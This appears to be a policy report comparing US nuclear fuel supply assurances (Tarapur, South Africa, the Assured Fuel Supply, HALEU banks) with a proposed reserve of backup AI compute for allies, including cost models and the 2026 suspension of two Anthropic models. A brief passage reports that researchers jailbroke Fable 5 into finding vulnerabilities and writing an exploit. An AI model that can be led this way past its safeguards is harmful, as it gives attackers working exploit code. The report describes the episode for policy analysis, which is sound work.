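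The effect in Europe is harder to isolate. The treaty behind Urenco dates from 1970, and France and its partners decided to build the Eurodif plant in 1973, so both projects were under way before the commission stopped taking orders. The closure still gave their customers a good reason to sign contracts. The expected shortage never came, because power companies cancelled many reactors. The American government was taking orders again by the end of the decade, but by the mid-1980s its share of the market had fallen to roughly half.

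The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission acted because it had run out of enrichment capacity, not to punish Brazil. Its foreign customers learned that a near-monopoly supplier could suddenly change its terms.

### Tarapur

General Electric built India's first two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the plant needed for thirty years, and India promised to buy it nowhere else. International inspectors had access to the plant.

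On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, not from Tarapur. American fuel kept arriving at Tarapur, with delays, while Congress worked on a new law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required countries to open all their nuclear sites to inspection to receive American fuel, except for the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Existing customers had about two years to comply. India refused to open its other sites and argued that an American statute could not change an agreement that ran until 1993.

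Under the Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided on each export licence. The president could overrule it, and Congress could then block the export by a vote of both houses. In 1978 the commissioners split two to two over a shipment to Tarapur, and President Jimmy Carter, who had signed the Act weeks earlier, authorised it. In May 1980 they unanimously refused two more shipments, requested in 1978 and 1979. Carter overruled them in June, arguing that the applications fell within the grace period and that a refusal would damage relations with India just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

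In September 1980 the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block fuel exports to India. Six days later the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them. If two senators had changed sides, India would have lost the fuel despite a signed agreement and the president's support.

Neither government wanted to repeat the fight, so in 1982 President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply Tarapur instead. France did so until the agreement expired, and China and later Russia followed. India also developed a substitute fuel that combined uranium with plutonium from its own reprocessing, so the American restrictions led to more work with plutonium.

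India remembered the episode when it negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States, concluded in 2008. The United States promised to support an Indian strategic fuel reserve to protect India's reactors against supply interruptions throughout their lifetimes, and to call on other supplier countries if deliveries stopped. President George W. Bush then told Congress that these commitments were political and not legally binding. India had evidently concluded that a buyer is safest holding the stock on its own territory.

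### South Africa

The United States began supplying South Africa's research reactor, SAFARI-1, with highly enriched uranium (HEU) in the 1960s. In 1974 South Africa's state power company also signed a contract for the American government to enrich fuel for two power reactors the company planned at Koeberg, near Cape Town.

The Ford administration stopped fuel exports for the research reactor in the mid-1970s. Opposition to apartheid was growing in Congress, and South Africa was building a pilot enrichment plant that it would not open to inspectors. The 1978 Act then blocked the Koeberg fuel too. The enrichment contract remained valid, but the NRC could not license the export while the pilot plant stayed closed to inspection.

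South Africa ran SAFARI-1 at reduced power and then fuelled it with uranium from the pilot plant. The country bought enriched uranium for Koeberg in Europe, with the help of American brokers, and had the assemblies made in France. The first Koeberg reactor started up in 1984. By then South Africa was building a larger enrichment plant to supply Koeberg.

South African officials later cited the American refusal as a reason for the larger plant. The refusal cannot explain the pilot plant, because Prime Minister John Vorster had announced the country's enrichment process in 1970, years before the United States withheld anything. The pilot plant produced the HEU for six bombs, which South Africa dismantled before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The refusal probably enlarged a programme that South Africa would have had anyway.

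### What the refusals say about the next one

Defenders of American reliability can fairly answer these cases by pointing out that, throughout the same years, the United States delivered fuel under contract to reactors in Western Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. India had tested a nuclear device, and South Africa was secretly making bombs. The fuel trade was meant to discourage both, so a supplier that kept delivering would have given up its best means of pressure. Neither country lost its power reactors, because France supplied the fuel instead.

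The reply has gaps, however. Iran had accepted inspection of all its nuclear sites, and nobody had accused it of a violation when the United States stopped supplying Tehran's research reactor after the 1979 revolution. Iran had already paid for fuel that never came, and it got no replacement until Argentina supplied one in the early 1990s. Canada stopped uranium shipments to Western Europe and Japan for most of 1977 to make them accept stricter conditions, though neither was suspected of building weapons.

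The United States was also more lenient with its allies. The 1978 Act required new consent rights over American uranium in Europe, and the European Community would not accept them. Congress exempted the Community for two years, and successive presidents then renewed the exemption every year until the mid-1990s. India asked for similar leniency but got only two years.

The United States is therefore unlikely to refuse fuel to a country that follows the rules and is on good terms with Washington, but the Iranian precedent is discouraging for one that follows the rules and has fallen out with Washington.

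The Tarapur case is also a warning to friendly buyers, because the rules changed after India had signed. India had a treaty-like agreement that set quantities and dates, and Congress came within two votes of overriding it. A foreign utility has no comparable claim on the AFS. An administration could withhold the fuel without a new law, because the Secretary of Energy and the State Department could decline to approve the sale.

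Congress understood the buyers' worry in 1978. In the same Act, it told the president to negotiate an international fuel authority and to propose an interim stockpile of low-enriched uranium (LEU) for countries that met conditions that included not building their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. The stockpile was never created, and Samuel Bodman's 2005 offer revived much the same bargain.

### How American buyers got access to the reserve

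Bodman had offered the reserve only to foreign countries. In 2008 Congress asked that American buyers be able to use it too, but this was only a recommendation because it appeared in the explanatory statement that accompanied the budget. The Department of Energy followed the recommendation in 2011 and cited it as the reason for admitting American power plants. Since then, buying from the reserve has been easier for American buyers, because the State Department reviews only sales for use abroad.

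American dependence on foreign enrichment, and later the ban on Russian uranium, strengthened the argument for using government stocks at home. In 2020 a White House working group on nuclear fuel proposed a separate Uranium Reserve, which would buy from American mines. The Exchange Monitor reported that this reserve would absorb the AFS if Congress approved. The original plan was to spend $1.5 billion over ten years to revive American mining and conversion, according to *UEC wins $17.8m award from Department of Energy to supply uranium concentrates*, but Congress provided an initial $75 million. Government auditors at GAO told the Department of Energy to improve its cost estimate before requesting more money.

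In 2022 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) invited offers for up to about a million pounds of concentrate, or 385 tonnes of uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *US uranium producers announce contracts and production ramp-ups*. It paid one producer $59.50 a pound and another $70.50. It also paid ConverDyn, which markets the output of the Metropolis conversion plant, $14 million to turn the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), according to S&P Global's *US DOE awards $14 million to US uranium converter for reserve program* (2023).

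This stock is natural uranium, so it must be enriched before power reactors that need enriched fuel can use it. Enriching the 385 tonnes to 4.95% would cost about $51 million at 2024 prices and yield about 38 tonnes of LEU, enough for one reload. The Uranium Reserve helped American miners more than it could help a reactor owner in an emergency.

### The Nuclear Fuel Security Act

In December 2023, Congress passed the Nuclear Fuel Security Act (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*), which orders the Secretary of Energy to merge the Uranium Reserve's operations into the AFS and to refill and expand the stock. The Secretary must consult American nuclear companies on this but has no duty to consult foreign buyers.

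New uranium for the AFS must be mined, converted and enriched in the United States. If that isn't practicable, the Secretary may use material from an allied or partner country. A refill would therefore compete with American reactors for the output of Urenco's plant in New Mexico.

The law still covers foreign buyers. The Secretary must maintain "a limited reserve" in case a "domestic or foreign recipient" loses its supply and cannot replace it through the normal market. Congress also listed the department's non-proliferation objectives among the reasons for a backup supply, so it did not turn the AFS into a purely domestic stock.

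Several provisions would make a sale easier. Congress exempted the AFS from the 1996 law's test of harm to the American uranium industry, which the department had expected to apply to some sales. It also told the NRC to give priority to decisions connected with the programme, as far as the atomic energy laws allow. The price must be reasonable compensation that takes fair market value into account, which gives the Secretary some room to sell below the market price. All three provisions would help both a foreign utility and the American utilities that might be competing with it.

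### Whether anyone has refilled the reserve

The department has not announced completing the merger or buying any uranium to enlarge the AFS. The stock in South Carolina is presumably still about 230 tonnes, the amount officials planned in 2011.

In March 2024 Congress provided up to $2.72 billion to carry out the Act, on condition that the United States first restricted imports of Russian uranium. The Biden administration planned to buy American-made LEU and chose six companies to compete for the orders, according to the Department of Energy's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Contracts to Buy U.S.-Sourced Low Enriched Uranium*. The government would have owned that uranium and could have put some of it in the AFS.

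GAO found in August 2026 that the department had since changed its approach and was paying companies to build capacity. The Department of Energy (2026) awarded $900 million each to Orano, for an LEU plant, and to American Centrifuge Operating (a Centrus company) and General Matter, for plants to make high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). The awards use $2.7 billion of the $2.72 billion. The companies can sell what they make to their own customers.

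Doubling the AFS would cost around $700 million before conversion. Another 230 tonnes would take about 1.8 million separative work units (SWU), or some $310 million at the 2024 spot price, and about 6.1 million pounds of concentrate, which would cost $360 million to $430 million at the prices the government paid miners for the Uranium Reserve. The roughly $20 million left from the appropriation would buy about a sixth of a reload.

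In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), NNSA asked for $63 million for reactor conversion and uranium supply, down from $143 million, mainly because it was ending a project to convert American research reactors. It planned to downblend hundreds of kilograms of surplus HEU that year for tritium production, research reactors and makers of medical isotopes. The AFS, which also came from surplus HEU, was not among the destinations.

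The Department of Energy requested no new money for 2027 for its programme on the availability of advanced nuclear fuels, according to its *Nuclear Energy FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. It intends to use leftover funds and the income from uranium sales, which a 2024 law lets it collect in a revolving fund. That fund covers transactions connected with the $2.72 billion, but it does not clearly cover sales from the old AFS stock, whose proceeds go to the Treasury under the 2011 rules.

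Paying for new plants may still be the better policy. A plant produces fuel every year, while a reserve can be emptied only once, and foreign customers gain if Urenco and Orano have less American demand to serve. But the new LEU capacity will not arrive before the waivers for Russian imports end. Officials told GAO in 2024 that they hoped to add about 100 tonnes of LEU a year, against about 400 tonnes of banned Russian imports, and expected companies to cover the other 300 with their own investments. If those investments come late, American utilities will have a use for the whole AFS in 2028.

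### A fuel bank for American projects

While the AFS has waited to be refilled, the government has set up another fuel bank to supply American reactor projects. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the department to release at least 20 tonnes of HALEU into a "readily available fuel bank", as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Savannah River Site could produce 3.1 MT of HALEU*. The order reserved the material for private projects on sites the department owns or controls, to power AI and other infrastructure.

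In the 2023 Act, Congress had already directed the Department of Energy to seek to provide 3 tonnes of HALEU by September 2024, another 8 by the end of 2025 and another 10 by June 2026. The department's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU) Allocation Process* gives first priority to the demonstration reactors of two American companies, X-energy and TerraPower, as the Act requires. If supplies run short after that, officials choose the projects that best serve the department's missions. Among other factors, they consider whether a project helps American companies export nuclear technology to allies, so foreign buyers may benefit indirectly.

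Enriching uranium to 19.75%, a common level for HALEU, takes about 41 SWU per kilogram of product, with tails at 0.25%. Twenty tonnes would take about 820,000 SWU, nearly half the enrichment work that went into the AFS.

HALEU has drawn far more applicants than the AFS. Fifteen companies asked for HALEU, and the department made conditional commitments to five of them in April 2025 and to three more applicants in August, according to Nuclear Engineering International. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reported a third round in July 2026, for NASA's planned nuclear-powered mission to Mars and for a small reactor that Radiant Industries is developing for the US Air Force. The AFS had received one application by May 2024. Developers apply for HALEU because they cannot buy enough of it commercially and the department will consider their applications without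 waiting for a crisis.

American customers have had to wait too. In April 2026 the department expected to have 21.2 tonnes of HALEU available by the end of 2028, two and a half years after the last date in the Act. The department may also take back an allocation from a project that is well behind schedule and give it to a more urgent one. A foreign utility waiting for the AFS has no statutory schedule and no allocation.

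Making HALEU also draws on the supply of ordinary reactor fuel, because enrichers use LEU as the feed. GAO cites an estimate that making 25 tonnes of HALEU a year would take about a fifth of existing American enrichment capacity. Surplus weapons uranium is also in demand. *Savannah River to supply 22.8 tons of uranium for DOE* (Weapons Complex Monitor, March 2026) reported plans to recover nearly 23 tonnes of uranium at DOE's site in South Carolina for fuel and the department's other needs. The 2023 Act directs the Secretary to consider HALEU from civilian stockpiles "intended for other purposes", if the department can replace the uranium in time.

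### Uranium from Japan

In 2026 Japan shipped 1.7 tonnes of HALEU to the United States, the largest single international shipment of the material in NNSA's history, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It came from the Fast Critical Assembly, a research programme that Japan had closed. NNSA sent it to its Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which will process it for American reactor developers. The shipment counts towards the 20-tonne fuel bank that Trump ordered and makes up about 8% of it.

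In this case an ally was supplying the United States with reactor material, the opposite of what Bodman had planned. There was little unfairness in this, since Japan had no more use for the uranium in a closed facility, and the United States has long removed sensitive material from civilian sites abroad to reduce the risk of theft. The shipment does show how the American government now ranks its needs. It assigned the 1.7 tonnes of scarce fuel to companies at home, although its 2027 budget request also mentions assuring LEU and HALEU for allies' reactors.

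### What the Secretary must do for a foreign buyer

Congress wrote that the Secretary "shall" merge the programmes, refill the stock and maintain a limited reserve for domestic or foreign recipients, so an administration that sold all the uranium and closed the AFS would be breaking the law.

Congress left most other questions to the Secretary. It set no size for the limited reserve, no date for refilling it, no share for foreign buyers, and no rule for choosing between foreign and American applicants. The Secretary sells on whatever terms he or she considers reasonable and appropriate. If two American utilities and one foreign utility applied in 2028 and there was not enough fuel for all three, the Secretary could sell everything to the Americans and still comply, because the reserve would have served "domestic or foreign" recipients. A refused foreign buyer would probably have little basis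 for a lawsuit.

The Act helps foreign buyers on one point. In 2024 the department described the AFS as a remedy for an unprecedented disruption of global supply, but Congress had used broader words in December 2023, referring to an event in which "a" recipient cannot obtain uranium under normal conditions. A single cut-off customer would meet that description, so a Secretary who wanted to help one could rely on the statute, although it does not require this.

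Under the 1978 Act, which still applies, the NRC must find that the buyer's country meets the export conditions before uranium from the AFS can leave the United States. Unless the buyer is one of the five recognised nuclear-armed states, these conditions include inspection of all its nuclear sites. The 2023 Act directs the NRC to act quickly but does not relax the conditions.

A foreign government that wants a firmer claim would need a separate agreement. Congress required the department to apply the 2023 Act consistently with US international obligations, so a binding promise of fuel to a particular country would limit the Secretary's freedom to put American buyers first. No such promise covers the AFS. When India pressed for supply guarantees in 2008, the United States wrote them into the agreement and then told Congress that they were not legally binding.

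## The case for a supplier government holding backup AI compute for allies

India obtained a political promise of backup fuel in 2008, but countries that depend on American companies for artificial intelligence (AI) have no published promise of that kind. AI companies train and run their models on accelerators, specialised chips that work together by the thousand in data centres. The industry calls this capacity compute. The United States controls about 75% of it, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025).

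An interruption in AI compute could do harm sooner than one in nuclear fuel, because a reactor can run for a year or more after deliveries stop. A hospital that sends its scans to a model in a foreign data centre loses the service as soon as the provider switches it off. To reassure its allies, a supplier government might therefore keep backup compute for them, much as the US Department of Energy keeps uranium in South Carolina.

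### Proposals for sharing AI

Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this kind of reserve. Since 2023, researchers have suggested several ways to share AI with countries that cannot build it themselves, but mostly for regular access rather than emergency backup.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool money from its member states, acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them. More speculatively, the paper suggests that it could give governments a legitimate way to get powerful AI and so reduce some of the pressure on states to race. Such a body would be more like the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank than the American Assured Fuel Supply (AFS), because no single supplier would own it.

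*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with other members, and keep chips away from countries that undercut the arrangement. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes "dedicated inference capacity", meaning accelerators set aside to run trained models for the recipient. This is close to a compute reserve, but O'Keefe did not describe it as a backup, and a member that broke the rules would risk losing it along with the other benefits.

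*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with a fuel bank. It proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which it likens to Eisenhower's "nuclear bank". Members could use the partnership's model remotely, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed body in a member country. A transfer would let the ally keep running the model if the remote service stopped, though Belfield's purpose was wider than insuring allies against that.

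*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides benefit sharing into sharing resources such as compute, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing profits. Two of its warnings also apply to backup compute. Sharing may be redundant if the market would spread AI anyway, and a powerful country may use it to pressure a weaker one.

Some analysts look at the problem from the buyer's position and rely less on a supplier's goodwill. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks mid-sized economies can hardly build the most advanced AI alone, and proposes that they pool their efforts. RAND Europe (2025) advised the EU to build infrastructure that other countries need, so that it can negotiate for continued access to compute and models.

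A compute reserve held by a supplier government is therefore a construction, which applies the design of the AFS to a different good.

### What allies can buy now

The main American offer is the American AI Exports Program, which President Donald Trump created by executive order on 23 July 2025. Companies form consortia and offer foreign buyers a complete package of accelerators and data centres, data systems, models, security, and applications for particular uses such as health care. By July 2026 the government had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It chose the first 33 consortia on 16 November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI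 "Super Intelligence". Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support with a single deal, without offering the whole package.

Most of the programme's benefits go to the sellers. American diplomats promote their packages, and officials give priority to their export licence applications and requests for federal finance. However, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) states that selection guarantees neither a licence nor financing. A consortium may also request political risk insurance, which normally compensates a company for losses caused by a government's actions. The call for proposals offers foreign customers no equivalent protection and no commitment to keep serving them through a shortage or dispute.

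Some governments have made their own deals. On 23 November 2026 Washington agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and customer checks. The announcement does not mention supply in a crisis. Having chips in the country gives Qatar some continuity, since they keep working if exports stop, but American companies would operate two-thirds of them.

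Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to models, had 24 signatories by the time of Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 the State Department also started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Faster trade and stronger supply chains make a shortage less likely, but allies still don't know what they would receive during one.

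American terms can also tighten after buyers have made plans. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials see a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report what they do.

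As far as public evidence shows, the United States is selling AI to its allies without guaranteeing their supply, though private contracts may contain firmer terms. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme as a tool of statecraft rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. A continuity guarantee would meet that test, because only the government can promise to keep licensing exports.

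### Three kinds of backup

A government could back up an ally's AI services with reserved accelerator time, a priority right, or stored model weights.

With reserved accelerator time, the supplier keeps a fixed number of accelerators in its own data centres available to the ally. A priority right is a contract that moves the ally ahead of other customers when a provider runs short. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and an ally with a copy can run the model on its own chips. The table matches each kind of backup to the ways supply can fail.

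| Backup | Outage at the usual data centre | Shortage | Provider withdraws | Supplier's government refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved accelerator time | Works, if the ally's software and data are ready at the reserve | Works, up to the reserved amount | Replaces the machines, but not a withdrawn model | Fails |
| Priority right | Works only if the provider has machines elsewhere | Works | Fails, if the same provider granted the right | Fails |
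| Stored model weights | Work only if the ally has other accelerators | Work only as far as the ally's accelerators go | Work, for the stored version | Work on accelerators the ally already has |

Reserved computing time, like the uranium in the AFS, which must still go to a fabricator, needs more work before an ally can use it. Before a tax office could use an accelerator, for example, engineers would have to install the right software, connect the data and test the whole system. An ally that left this work until an emergency could spend weeks on it. Rehearsals a few times a year would solve most of the problem and would also show whether the reserve existed.

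A priority right to compute costs little because nobody has to keep machines idle, but its value depends on who grants it. An ally would lose its priority if the one cloud company that promised it left the market, so the ally would want a government to bind several providers at once.

Reserved computing time and priority rights don't protect allies if the supplier government refuses access for political reasons, because the machines are in its territory and the companies must obey its orders. The American government could block both with a directive like that of 12 June 2026, which suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

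Stored weights are files, and unlike with uranium or compute, running a model does not use them up. One copy can serve for weeks or years, though it goes out of date as developers release better models. It is also useless without accelerators, so it works as a backup for countries that have some compute of their own and lack only the model.

Suppliers have good reasons to refuse. Each copy of a model held abroad is another that thieves can steal, and O'Keefe warns that a country could leave a sharing agreement and keep the weights and the compute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a possible technical solution that uses secure hardware attached to accelerators to enforce agreed rules on their use. A developer could load a model onto such devices in other countries so that nobody could take it back, and each country could use it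 privately. The same paper finds that a rule obliging states to share would be hard to implement without a trusted third party acting rather like an escrow agent, which again raises the question of who controls the release.

An ally may not need a special arrangement for less sensitive models. The American programme accepts packages with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, provided the developers are not from a "country of concern". A buyer could keep its own copy of the model, as far as the licence allows, and the supplier could not easily withdraw it.

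### Why a supplier's reserve could make sense

The best argument for a supplier's reserve is that the United States already has the capacity. It is a weak supplier of enrichment, but its share of world compute is 15 times that of the EU. If every AI data centre in the EU failed, American providers could replace them all with a fifteenth of their own compute. The Carnegie Endowment (June 2026) judged that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, although limited grid capacity, permits and local opposition are slowing them.

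A supplier country can have a lot of computing capacity and still have none to spare. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that American AI companies cannot get enough chips and that the shortage also leaves fewer for the export programme (CNAS 2026). Any reserve would therefore take machines from other users.

In return for that sacrifice, Washington would get help with its export controls on chips. O'Keefe notes that a Taiwanese company makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and that a Dutch company is the only source of the lithography machines that produce them. American controls work only if Taiwan and the Netherlands cooperate, and the United States could offer backup compute as part of the exchange. Because these allies hold something that the United States needs, they would have some means of making it keep its promise, which small countries buying reactor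 fuel have rarely had.

A trusted reserve could also save allies from building data centres they would seldom use. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States help other countries obtain useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for "sovereign frontier compute", the national capacity to develop the most advanced models. A reserve might also reduce that demand by insuring allies against interruption. If ten governments each keep a spare data centre while chips are scarce, they tie up hardware that all ten could use.

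The argument for backup compute lacks the most important part of the argument for a fuel bank, which is that extra enrichment plants are dangerous because they can make bomb material. The main drawback of an extra data centre is its expense, and O'Keefe himself points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Allies may also want their own machines to keep data at home, develop local companies or have a say in how models behave, and an American reserve would not meet those aims. The economic case for a reserve has to rest on cost, which is less favourable than it was for uranium.

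### A stock and a standby service

Compute, unlike uranium, cannot be stored. If an accelerator sits idle for an hour, that hour of work is lost. A government that wants to offer six weeks of compute must therefore have the machines available all year round.

The average American reactor uses about 21 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, so six weeks' supply is about 2.4 tonnes. At roughly $3 million a tonne, about what it would now cost to enlarge the AFS, that stock is worth about $7.4 million. The government pays for it once, and if it borrows the money at 5%, the yearly cost is about $370,000 plus storage.

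Now suppose that an ally's public services run on 10,000 accelerators, a thirtieth of the number that Qatar may import. Six weeks' cover takes all 10,000, because the services need them at the same time. At an illustrative rent of $2 for each accelerator-hour, the sums are:

- Standby for a year: 10,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 = $175 million
- Use in a six-week emergency: 10,000 × 1,008 hours × $2 = $20 million

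Holding a dollar's worth of emergency uranium costs about 5 cents a year, compared with about $8.70 for a dollar's worth of emergency compute. The compute figure does not depend on the rent, which cancels out. If the emergency came once in ten years, the government would spend $1.75 billion on standby to deliver $20 million worth of compute.

Keeping the machines switched off would save little. If an accelerator and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, switching it off saves 12 cents an hour, or 6% of a $2 hourly rent. Much of the rest of the rent pays for hardware that loses value as better chips appear, whether or not anyone uses it. By contrast, the uranium stored in South Carolina for the American Assured Fuel Supply is still good reactor fuel after more than a decade.

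The ally can reduce the bill by deciding in advance which uses of AI could wait. If 2,000 accelerators were enough to keep hospitals and emergency services running, standby would cost $35 million a year.

### Lending out the reserve

The government can recover much more of its costs by renting the accelerators to customers who agree to leave when an ally needs them. Many kinds of work can be interrupted. A company training a model can resume from its last save, and a laboratory can pause a simulation. A service that answers patients or taxpayers in real time cannot rent on these terms. Westinghouse already uses most of the American Assured Fuel Supply on similar terms.

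The net yearly cost is then

N × 8,760 × p × (1 − u × d)

where N is the number of accelerators, p the full hourly rent, u the share of hours that the government manages to let, and d the price that interruptible customers pay as a fraction of the full rent. The table applies this to 10,000 accelerators at $2. The letting rates and discounts are assumptions, chosen to show the range.

| Share of hours let | Price, as a share of full rent | Income, $ million a year | Net cost, $ million a year |
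|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 175 |
| 80% | 50% | 70 | 105 |
| 90% | 70% | 110 | 65 |
| 95% | 90% | 150 | 25 |

An emergency would not add to the government's cost if the ally paid the full rent. If the government normally rented out 90% of the hours at 70% of the full rent, it would lose about $13 million from its usual customers over the six weeks and collect $20 million from the ally.

The discount would depend on how much notice customers got before having to give up the machines. An ally whose data centre has burned down needs machines within hours, while one whose provider has announced its departure can wait weeks. The government could therefore keep a small part of the reserve idle and rent out the rest on longer notice at a higher price. A priority right goes further, because the government holds no machines and other customers give up theirs only when the ally calls. Those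 customers lose out unless they agreed to this beforehand in return for a discount.

Who rents the machines would matter politically. The Department of Energy could use them for its own research, but all 24 partners in its Genesis programme are American, according to War on the Rocks. If the customers whose access can be interrupted are American too, officials will have to cut off domestic users each time a foreign government asks for computing power.

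### Sharing one reserve among ten allies

Pooling lowers the cost further, because allies rarely have accidents at the same time. Suppose ten allies each need 10,000 accelerators for six weeks once every ten years. Each is then in an emergency for a fraction q = 6/520 of the time, or 1.15%. If the emergencies are independent, the chance that three or more allies need help at a given moment is

1 − (1 − q)^10 − 10q(1 − q)^9 − 45q²(1 − q)^8 = 0.00017

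which amounts to about an hour and a half a year. A pool of 20,000 accelerators would therefore nearly always be enough, where ten separate reserves would need 100,000. With 90% of hours let at 70% of the rent, the pool would cost $130 million a year, or $13 million for each ally.

An ally should pay that if its expected loss without the pool is higher. If an emergency happens once in ten years, the six weeks without service would have to cost the ally more than $130 million to justify the payment. That seems plausible for a country that runs its hospitals or tax collection on AI, but much less plausible for one whose officials use it to draft letters.

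The assumption that allies would lose compute independently of one another is reasonable for fires and faulty equipment, but not for a chip shortage or the withdrawal of a large provider. Either would affect most of the ten allies in the same month, and the pool could serve only two of them. The AFS has the same limitation when many reactors need it at once. To be covered in a general shortage, each ally would need 10,000 accelerators of its own in the reserve, which would raise its annual cost from $13 million to $65 million.

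## Whether allies could rely on a compute reserve held by the supplier

An ally that paid $13 million a year for a share of a pooled reserve would be buying a promise that American officials would let it use the machines when it asked. The United States has never had to keep such a promise under the American Assured Fuel Supply (AFS). Experience with uranium still suggests what an ally should check: who decides on a release, how soon a refusal would cause harm, who gets priority in a shortage, and where the reserve is. There has also been a recent test in AI. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals, including those of allied countries, from two advanced AI models, and most users did not regain access for 19 days.

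### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, an American AI company, released the two models on 9 June, both versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use the company's models to find and fix software flaws.

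At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

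The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found they could do the same things. Whether or not the concern about China and Russia was justified, the government's response to it also ended access in Britain and Canada.

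Britain spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for the whole world than for one country, City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban as AI ‘kill switch’* reported. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

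On 26 June Lutnick eased the ban, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, all American, and to their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when Glasswing's international members could have Mythos 5, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

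The government continued to control releases by less formal means. At its request, OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners it had named to officials, then launched them widely in July after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models in early August but declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework bars sharing models with foreign governments. An ally negotiating for backup would therefore not know whether American officials were allowed to provide it.

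### Who can stop the service

A sale from the AFS to a foreign utility needs the approval of the Secretary of Energy and the State Department, and then an export licence. The Commerce Department needed no other department's approval to cut off the two models. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they do not have to sign off on these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

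The State Department is an obstacle for a utility that wants uranium. In June, the bigger problem for allies was arguably that Commerce did not have to consult the State Department, which is responsible for relations with them.

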